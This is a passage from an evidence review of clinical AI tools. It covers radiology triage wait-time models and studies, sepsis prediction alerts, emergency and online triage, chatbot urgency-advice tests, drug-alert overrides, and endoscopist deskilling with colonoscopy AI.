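A triage tool brings little or no benefit if the flagged condition is not urgent or if the tool sorts patients badly. A tool that flagged scans at random, or flagged every scan, would leave sick and healthy patients with the same average wait as before. The benefit is also small when the queue is nearly empty. When the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, the average wait without a tool is only about four minutes.

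### What the models assume away

Some assumptions affect only the size of the numbers. If every scan took exactly 10 minutes, all the waits in the third illustration would halve, because no long reads would hold up the queue. A second radiologist would also shorten the waits. In Thompson and colleagues' model, letting emergency scans go first made little difference to the time the tool saved, even when half of all scans were emergencies.

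Other assumptions may hide harm. The formulas give averages for a steady flow of patients, but real hospitals have quiet and busy periods, and the patient who is harmed may be one who waits far longer than average. The models also assume that, without the tool, the radiologist reads scans strictly in order of arrival. In practice, doctors phone about patients they are worried about, and a tool adds less where that already works well. It could even cause harm if doctors stopped calling because they expected the software to find the urgent scans.

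Mastrianni and colleagues also treat the tools' errors as independent of one another and allow each patient only one disease per type of scan. They report that QuCAD's predictions for a single tool had been validated with real-world data, but that nobody had yet confirmed those of multi-QuCAD, the version for several tools, because it is difficult to collect the diagnoses and times for every scan in a queue. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* has listed multi-QuCAD since May 2026, for developers and for clinicians who want to test their own reading list. The testing described there compares the simulation with the formulas, which can reveal a programming mistake but not a wrong assumption that both share.

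The most important thing the queueing models leave out is the radiologist's own judgement. They count only the time until someone reads the scan, and implicitly assume that the reading order doesn't affect how well she reads it. In the second illustration, the clinician misses half of the patients with disease whom the tool has not flagged. If both effects apply, a patient whose disease the tool has missed waits 47 minutes instead of 40, and the radiologist then has a 50% chance of missing the disease too.

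## Field studies of triage tools

Queueing models predict that a triage tool shortens waits for the patients it flags and lengthens them for everyone else. Field studies could test both predictions, but most researchers have measured waits only for the patients the tool was meant to help.

### Pulmonary embolism in Chicago

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) studied software at the University of Chicago that moves chest scans with a suspected embolism to the front of the reading list. They analysed 11,252 scans, 4,694 from before the hospital introduced the software and 6,558 from after. For the scans that showed an embolism, they measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report.

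| Minutes to first report | Before | After | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours, mean | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (margin of error 5.9 to 38.6) |
| Working hours, median | 35.4 | 22.4 | 13.0 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays, mean | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) |
| Nights, weekends and holidays, median | 24.7 | 26.0 | −1.3 |

The hospital was busier in working hours, so there was a longer queue to reorder. A new scan of any type arrived about every two minutes in working hours and every three minutes at other times. QuCAD, the FDA researchers' simulation, predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes outside them, close to the observed savings. But the prediction assumed that three radiologists were reading, and the department usually had three or four. With four, the predicted saving in working hours was almost zero.

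These figures exclude patients without an embolism, whose scans might have waited longer. Patients whose embolism the software missed are counted in the average wait but not reported separately. At the sensitivity the manufacturer reported, the software would have missed about 100 of the 1,060 patients with an embolism in the later period.

Flagging probably delayed the other scans very little. The radiologists also read many other kinds of scan, so flagged scans made up only about 0.5% of their work list. By the conservation law for queues, patients with unflagged scans would have waited less than half a minute longer on average. Patients whose embolism the tool missed therefore waited only slightly longer than under the old system, although they did not get the faster report that flagged patients got. Timestamps can't show whether radiologists read unflagged scans less carefully.

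### What before-and-after comparisons can show

The Chicago study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could also explain the result. The later period lasted 29 months and ended in April 2022, so it began a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals postponed many routine daytime scans during the pandemic, and the share of chest scans in the study that came from outpatients fell from 11.1% to 7.1%. The postponements alone could have produced the pattern in the table, with a shorter queue in working hours and little change on nights and weekends.

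The difference in time saved between working hours and other times is also less certain than it looks. It is about 19 minutes, with a margin of error from roughly −2 to 41 minutes. Thompson and colleagues also had to discard 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because staff had entered a completion time later than the report itself.

A before-and-after study can show convincingly that waits changed. A large, sudden drop in the week a hospital switches on a tool would be hard to explain otherwise. To attribute a gradual or modest change to the tool, researchers need a comparison group from the same months, such as a type of scan the software does not process.

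For patients whose doctors suspected an embolism, Thompson and colleagues cite earlier studies of this kind of software at three hospitals, which found average savings of 7, 8 and 12 minutes. Only the 12-minute saving was statistically significant, but the results are compatible because all three savings are small.

Results differ more for incidental embolisms, which radiologists find on scans done for another reason, such as checking on a cancer. At one hospital the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes, while another hospital found no significant change. A tool can only save that much time where reports are already delayed by days. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) found that CT reports took 4.5 days on average at one London hospital trust, and projects that software could allow same-day diagnosis.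 The evaluation also found 11 embolisms that the original reports had missed, so patients there might benefit from better detection as well as faster reports.

### Unflagged brain scans

*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021) is unusual in reporting wait times for unflagged scans. The software checked 8,723 head scans for bleeding inside the skull, and the researchers measured how long each scan waited before a radiologist opened it.

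| Patients | Flagged scans | Median wait, flagged | Median wait, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 201 of 3,599 | 14 min | 16 min |
| Inpatients | 1,457 of 3,587 | 298 min | 298 min |
| Outpatients | 39 of 418 | 35 min | 326 min |

Outpatients with flagged scans clearly moved ahead of the others. Emergency patients gained almost nothing because radiologists already opened their scans within about 15 minutes. The software flagged two in five inpatient scans, so each flagged scan had far fewer unflagged ones to move ahead of.

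These figures compare flagged and unflagged scans from the same period, so they do not show whether unflagged patients waited longer than they would have without the software. The 326 minutes might have been the normal wait for an outpatient. The unflagged group also included 205 patients whose bleeds the software missed, and the table averages their waits with those of thousands of healthy people.

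*Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (2023) found one other study that had put such software at the start of the reading process. In that study, the median time to a report for flagged routine scans fell from 512 minutes to 19. The radiologists did not know that software had changed the order, so the flags could not have influenced how they read the scans. The review notes that neither study examined the harm from delaying unflagged scans. It reports a miss rate of 7.5% for the second program, but this divides the 26 missed bleeds by all 347 scans. Only 86 scans showed a bleed, so the program missed 30% of the scans with bleeds, and those patients stayed in the slow queue.

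Other researchers did not count the misses. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* (2024) describes a careful search of medical records for patients who might have benefited from a faster report on a bleed, but the researchers did not re-examine the 2,018 scans that the software had marked negative. In *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025) found sensitivities from 68.2% to 99.7% for commercial programs that detect bleeds, so the number of misses could vary widely between hospitals.

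The case for triage software is stronger in strokes caused by a blocked artery. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) cites a study in which such software was associated with a 23-minute shorter time from arrival to the puncture of an artery, the first step in removing the clot. The time saved was in treatment, not just in reporting. The FDA researchers' conference poster estimated that 3.9% of patients end up less disabled for every 15 minutes saved. At that rate, about 6% of these patients would benefit if the software caused the whole difference.

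### A randomised trial of chest X-rays

LungIMPACT, a trial in five English hospital trusts, avoided most of the problems of before-and-after studies by randomly choosing the days on which software could change the reading order. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by general practitioners and other primary care staff. On the chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays forward for immediate reporting. Radiologists and radiographers could see the software's marks every day, so the trial tested the effect of prioritisation rather than the effect of having AI.

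| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and the stage at which doctors found the cancers did not differ significantly either.

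Even the 13 hours may be an overestimate. X-rays often waited two days for a report, so those from days with prioritisation shared a queue with those from days without it. A flagged X-ray from Tuesday could overtake an unflagged one from Monday, lengthening the wait in the comparison group. Because this would exaggerate any benefit, the lack of effect on diagnosis is more convincing.

The result is probably mainly due to the wait for a CT scan rather than the wait for the X-ray report. Patients in England typically waited about 15 days for a chest CT, and a report that arrived half a day earlier did not free up an appointment. Only 88 CT scans took place on the same day as the X-ray with prioritisation, compared with 84 without it. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a same-day CT, and the median time to diagnosis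 fell from 63 days to 32.

That contrast also shows why before-and-after studies of AI can mislead. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish hospital where the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after it introduced X-ray software. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a member of staff to guide patients through the process. Any of these changes might explain the seven-day reduction.

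A post hoc analysis of the trial covered patients whose cancer the software missed. The software had classified the X-rays of 55 of the 558 patients with lung cancer as normal. The human reporter detected an abnormality in 22 of these cases, and the median time to diagnosis was 50 days, compared with 38 days when both the reporter and the software detected one. This difference could be due to chance. In the other 33 cases neither detected anything, and diagnosis took 177 days. This analysis combined days with and without prioritisation, so it cannot show whether moving other X-rays forward made these patients wait longer.

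Another 53 patients had an X-ray that the software marked as abnormal and the reporter called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days. But the software also raised 11,284 false alarms for opacities, which are pale patches on the lung, compared with 7,931 correct ones, so these cases alone do not show that reporters should have trusted it more.

Software that speeds up reading might help unflagged patients too. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore report 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual order, and later report the same ones with a reordered list and a tool that drafted the reports. The median time to write a report fell from two minutes to about half a minute, and even normal X-rays spent less time in the queue. However, the researchers measured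 waiting from the start of a reading session, so their figures don't measure how long patients waited.

### Why faster reports may not save lives

A report can save a life only if it changes the patient's care. A doctor who strongly suspects an embolism may start an anticoagulant before the scan, so a faster report may not change the treatment. In other cases, a later stage of care delays the patient, as in LungIMPACT. The time savings may also not go to the patients who need them most, since the largest savings on brain scans went to outpatients.

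Most studies are also too small, so they could miss a real effect on deaths. Suppose 5% of patients with an embolism die and faster reports would reduce this to 4%. Researchers would need about 6,700 patients in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The Chicago study had 623 patients with an embolism before the software and 1,060 after.

### Sepsis alerts

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation, a test by outside researchers on patients whose data Epic had not used to develop the model. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

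Results elsewhere varied widely. Researchers usually summarise such models by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that validations of Epic's first model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

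Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The first version ran silently, so they could compare both versions on the same patients.

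| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site. The shares of alerted patients apply if each health system sets its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. With the new version, that threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across the health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

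The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The second version gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, that was 30% of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model detected only about 42% of Michigan's patients with sepsis.

The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. If both the software and the staff missed a patient's sepsis, that patient would count as healthy and the software as correct in not flagging them.

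The alerts could still be useful, because correct ones came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But an early alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model reduced deaths. They found no sign that it worked disproportionately badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity.

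In San Diego, Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared periods before and after two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER, another sepsis warning model. In-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. This is among the better results for such tools, but other changes between the two periods could explain some of the fall. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in which emergency doctors and pharmacists saw a sepsis warning for some patients and not for others. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the warning group and 3.0 hours in the other group.

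False alarms may take staff time away from other patients. With the second version of Epic's sepsis tool, staff would have to assess between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues counted these alerts but did not measure what the nurses would otherwise have been doing.

### Emergency departments

Triage nurses in emergency departments already make errors, so the fair test of software is whether it makes fewer or less harmful ones. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (2019) used records from 135,470 adult visits to predict which patients would need critical care or a hospital bed. The models under-rated fewer critically ill patients than the usual triage scale and over-rated fewer patients who did not need admission. Because the study used only past records, it did not test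 the models in a working department, where a nurse would see the software's rating and might reject it, or follow it when it was wrong.

*Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients* (2022) tested the app Ada on 378 patients in an emergency waiting room. Compared with the triage nurse, the app under-triaged 34 of them (8.9%). The rate was this low partly because the app told 56% of the patients to seek emergency treatment, while the nurse rated only 20% as urgent. The app and the nurse agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance. If a hospital used such an app to set the order of treatment, the urgent queue would be almost three times as long as under the nurse's ratings.

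*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026), which tested language models on emergency triage, found that the methods best at reducing over-triage were not reliably good at reducing under-triage. A hospital that looks only at overall accuracy could choose the more dangerous program.

An average can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients* (2024) looked for such groups in existing triage at two hospitals. At the hospital in Trondheim, Norway, younger patients were more likely to be under-triaged, possibly because most triage systems are designed around adults. Software that learns from nurses' past ratings could reproduce that pattern. Some of these errors were probably harmless, because the study counted anyone who went directly to the operating room as highly urgent, and that can include people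 with a broken ankle.

### Symptom checkers and online triage

Patients use online triage before any clinician has seen them. In England, they submitted 8.3 million online consultations in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews prospective studies of automated triage with real primary care patients. Four studies met its criteria. All of them tested tools that followed human-written rules, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

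| Country | Standard for comparison | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Nurse | 151 of 877 (17%) | 255 of 877 (29%) |
| Canada | Physician | 9 of 581 (2%) | 76 of 281 emergency patients (27%) |
| Netherlands | Telephone triage nurse | 14 of 126 (11%) | 10 of 126 (8%) |
| United States | Emergency visit within 48 hours | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | Not reported |

The studies defined their terms so differently that the percentages are hard to compare. The Canadian researchers counted under-triage only if it could have caused harm. The Finnish tool was "safe" for 97.6% of patients even though it under-triaged 17%, because the researchers judged most of that under-triage safe enough. They reviewed the 21 unsafe cases individually and concluded that no patient's safety had been compromised. In the Dutch study, 4,456 people answered the survey but only 126 had their advice compared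 with a nurse's, and people who agree to a second assessment may not be typical.

None of the four studies assessed adverse events, and none compared triage accuracy between patient groups, although three recorded age and sex. A tool that worked well for most patients but badly for elderly ones could have produced the reported figures.

Symptom checkers can also change the demand for care. *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker* (2020) counted 26,646 assessments in an American health system. More than half ended with advice to get medical help the same day or sooner, and only 1% with advice that it was safe to manage at home. The advice alone does not show what these people would otherwise have done. If they would have waited a few days, the tool added to clinics' workload, but if they would have gone to an emergency department, it may have reduced demand there.

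Some tools seem to help people avoid unnecessary care. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025) reports a randomised test in which laypeople judged how urgent written cases were before and after consulting either Ada or ChatGPT. Ada raised its users' accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, mostly because they recognised more cases that needed no doctor. ChatGPT left its users' overall accuracy unchanged, and they recognised fewer of those cases afterwards.

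### Tests of chatbots' urgency advice

A 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Many wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor. The tests below used invented or rewritten cases, so they measure the chatbots' advice, not patient outcomes.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65% of responses to cases that people could manage at home, though it never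 recommended an emergency department for these cases.

The 52% comes from only four cases, which described a severe asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such error in another 128 responses to more typical emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis. The 52% therefore does not apply to emergencies in general, but ChatGPT Health may well miss those that are still developing. The test found no significant difference between Black and white patients, although a difference of up to 14 percentage points in under-triage remained possible.

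The format of the test also mattered. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergency cases to six general-purpose models, but did not test ChatGPT Health. The models under-triaged in 17% of responses in the original format. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to choose a letter.

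The higher figure does not necessarily mean worse advice. All the free-form answers counted as under-triage recommended care on the same day, and many models told the patient to go to an emergency department if certain symptoms were present. Scorers have to assign one letter to such an answer, even though the patient still has to decide which part applies. The paper gives good reason to distrust any single error rate, but it does not show that patients would understand the longer answers correctly.

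A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in recognising its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 responses that under-rated a psychiatric emergency, and in nearly all their correct answers.

Hua and colleagues tested whether 11 chatbot models ask for more information when they need it. They divided cases into stages, so that a patient might first mention only dizziness and add other symptoms later. The models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where they should have, even when instructed to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. In the rest, they mostly recommended some kind of care too early. A telephone nurse who did this would send some callers to hospital unnecessarily and reassure others before asking about the symptom that mattered.

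## Long-term use, ignored alerts and loss of skill

Clinicians in experiments use a tool for an hour or two, but hospital staff may use one for years. In that time they can learn to ignore it, or get out of practice at the work it does for them. The largest records of long-term use concern drug alerts, because ordering programs store each alert and the doctor's response.

### How often doctors override drug alerts

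A doctor overrides an alert by closing it and continuing with the order. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, although the software classed all of these interactions as very severe. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. The software there displayed 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered for inpatients.

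Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at another Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts. The reasons they chose most often were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did so, most of these overrides followed the advice. Some doctors, however, may have picked whichever reason closed the alert fastest.

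Someone has to read the patient's record to find out whether an override was justified. Across the studies in the review, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Nearly half of the alerts there concerned one pair of anti-clotting drugs. The program also checked for interactions over too long a period, so it presumably warned about some drugs patients were no longer taking.

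In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers considered only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher across all drugs.

Clinicians may still override important alerts after many unimportant ones have been removed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that had already removed many unimportant drug interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. Reviewers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 158 of them (32%) inappropriate. In 34 of these cases, the drugs put the patient at risk of serotonin syndrome, which can be fatal.

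On these figures, inappropriate overrides made up about 3% of all alerts at the teaching hospital (3.2% of 88.2%) and perhaps as many as 19% in the primary care practices (32% of 60%). The comparison is rough, because the reviewers used different standards and the practices' figure comes from the clinicians with the highest override rates. Still, it shows why a hospital should not judge its alerts by the override rate alone, since doctors who override nine alerts in ten may nearly always be right to do so.

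### Overload or habit

Alert fatigue could come from overload, where clinicians receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. That would be a reason to remove poor alerts. It could also happen because clinicians become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times, which would be a reason to change how alerts look from time to time.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

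Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders. But the likelihood of accepting any one reminder was 30% lower for each extra reminder a clinician received per visit, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Repeats were reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. If a clinician overrode a drug alert once, they overrode the repeats 99.9% of the time.

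Ancker and colleagues think this pattern fits overload, but dismissing reminders could also cause clinicians to see more of them and more repeats. A vaccine reminder, for example, will probably reappear at the next visit if nobody acts on it. The study compared clinicians with each other and could not separate these effects.

To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. This is weak evidence against desensitisation, because the clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year and may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from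 about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Doctors' response to an alert can stay steady for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of these alerts overall, and between 34% and 40% in each year from 2020 to 2024. The published counts imply that they overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before but only 4% for other patients, so they seem to have been using what they knew about the patient.

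### Ignoring a tool and relying on it

A clinician can ignore a tool's alerts and still rely on it too much. According to ISMP, people's trust in a system depends on how reliable that system has seemed to them. ISMP cites a 2007 paper by Campbell, Sittig and colleagues for the claim that people question automation less once they think it is right at least 70% of the time.

A program's alerts can be far less reliable than its silence. The imaginary sepsis alarm was usually wrong when it sounded and almost always right when it was silent, so a nurse who learned from experience would come to doubt its alarms and trust its silence. A doctor may close nearly every drug interaction alert, usually with good reason, yet assume that a prescription is safe if no alert appears. That assumption is also usually right, because most prescriptions are safe. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may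 respond to alerts about as often as responding proves worthwhile. That would explain the dismissals without assuming carelessness.

The override studies cannot show how common this combination is, because they count only responses to alerts that appeared. The best evidence that people take the absence of an alert to mean there is no problem still comes from experiments such as Lyell's with medical students.

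Distrust may sometimes protect clinicians from both problems. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant considered the hospital's alerts ineffective and said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

### Colonoscopy in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known medical test of Bainbridge's prediction that automation erodes skill. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The share of colonoscopies in which an endoscopist finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

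In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy. As part of a larger trial, it turned on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the about three months before the software was introduced with those done on "off" days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

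| Period | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The last row of the table shows that even with AI on, endoscopists found adenomas in fewer patients than before they had it, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because endoscopists in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

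The fall in detection rates may have causes other than loss of skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from a waiting list may differ from those whom doctors examine sooner, and the researchers could not fully adjust for such differences because they did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

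If AI did cause the fall, "loss of skill" may be the wrong name for it. An endoscopist with decades of experience is unlikely to forget how to recognize an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI helped them. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a published reply, interpret this as a sign that endoscopists were waiting for the software's marks instead of searching the bowel systematically. Endoscopists might be able to break such a habit faster than they could regain a lost skill.

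van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, call the change "skill reallocation". When software reliably finds growths, endoscopists can spend more attention on exposing the whole bowel or on deciding what to do about each growth. That is not harmful, they argue, unless hospitals let the skills that staff need without AI disappear. This may be what happens, but the Polish study did not measure where the endoscopists' attention went. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, so there was neither an obvious gain nor an obvious loss in the most important finds. In their reply to the letters, the study's authors describe their work as a way to generate hypotheses rather than a definitive answer.

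### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

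| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last periods, but the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The experienced group gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. If the Polish endoscopists mainly missed smaller adenomas, the Norwegian measure could not have detected a similar change.

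Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. They suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so endoscopists used it for only some patients, as in Poland. Over three years, detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had high detection rates beforehand continued to improve without it, and the rest did not change significantly. But people can improve over three years for many reasons, and this improvement could have hidden a small loss caused by AI.

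In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that endoscopists in the Japanese data found invasive cancers more than twice as often without AI as with it, which might mean that the software distracts them with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answer that there were only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that these averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference. They think the patients probably differed in some unrecorded way. The group's percentages for high-grade adenomas, 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, seem to be shares of all the growths found rather than of patients. The numbers of these adenomas, 79 and 72 in groups of equal size, are nearly the same. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, but 47 cases from a single hospital are not enough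 to show whether the software caused it.

Given the Norwegian and Japanese results, a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists seems less likely than it did from the Polish figures alone. A temporary drop on days without AI is still quite possible.

### Never learning the skill

Researchers can measure an experienced endoscopist's loss of skill by comparison with earlier performance. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never have learned to search unaided and has no earlier unaided performance to compare, so researchers have to compare such trainees with others who learned without AI. Jason Dominitz, who directs colorectal cancer screening for the US Veterans Health Administration, asked in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* whether trainees will learn to look for green boxes rather than for polyps.

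The very limited evidence so far does not support this fear. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who trained with AI with three who trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, those who trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's frequent marks taught trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

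The study included 6,000 patients but only six endoscopists, who were not randomly assigned to their training. One gifted or careless trainee could account for much of the difference. The less experienced Norwegians had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so their results may not apply to someone who learns with AI from the first day.

### Weakness that nobody measures

Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, report a much larger study, which randomly assigned veterans' hospitals to receive the software or not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it. This is good evidence that having AI available helps endoscopists find more adenomas. The study cannot show whether endoscopists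 became worse at finding adenomas when the AI was off, because the researchers did not know which colonoscopies were done with it on.

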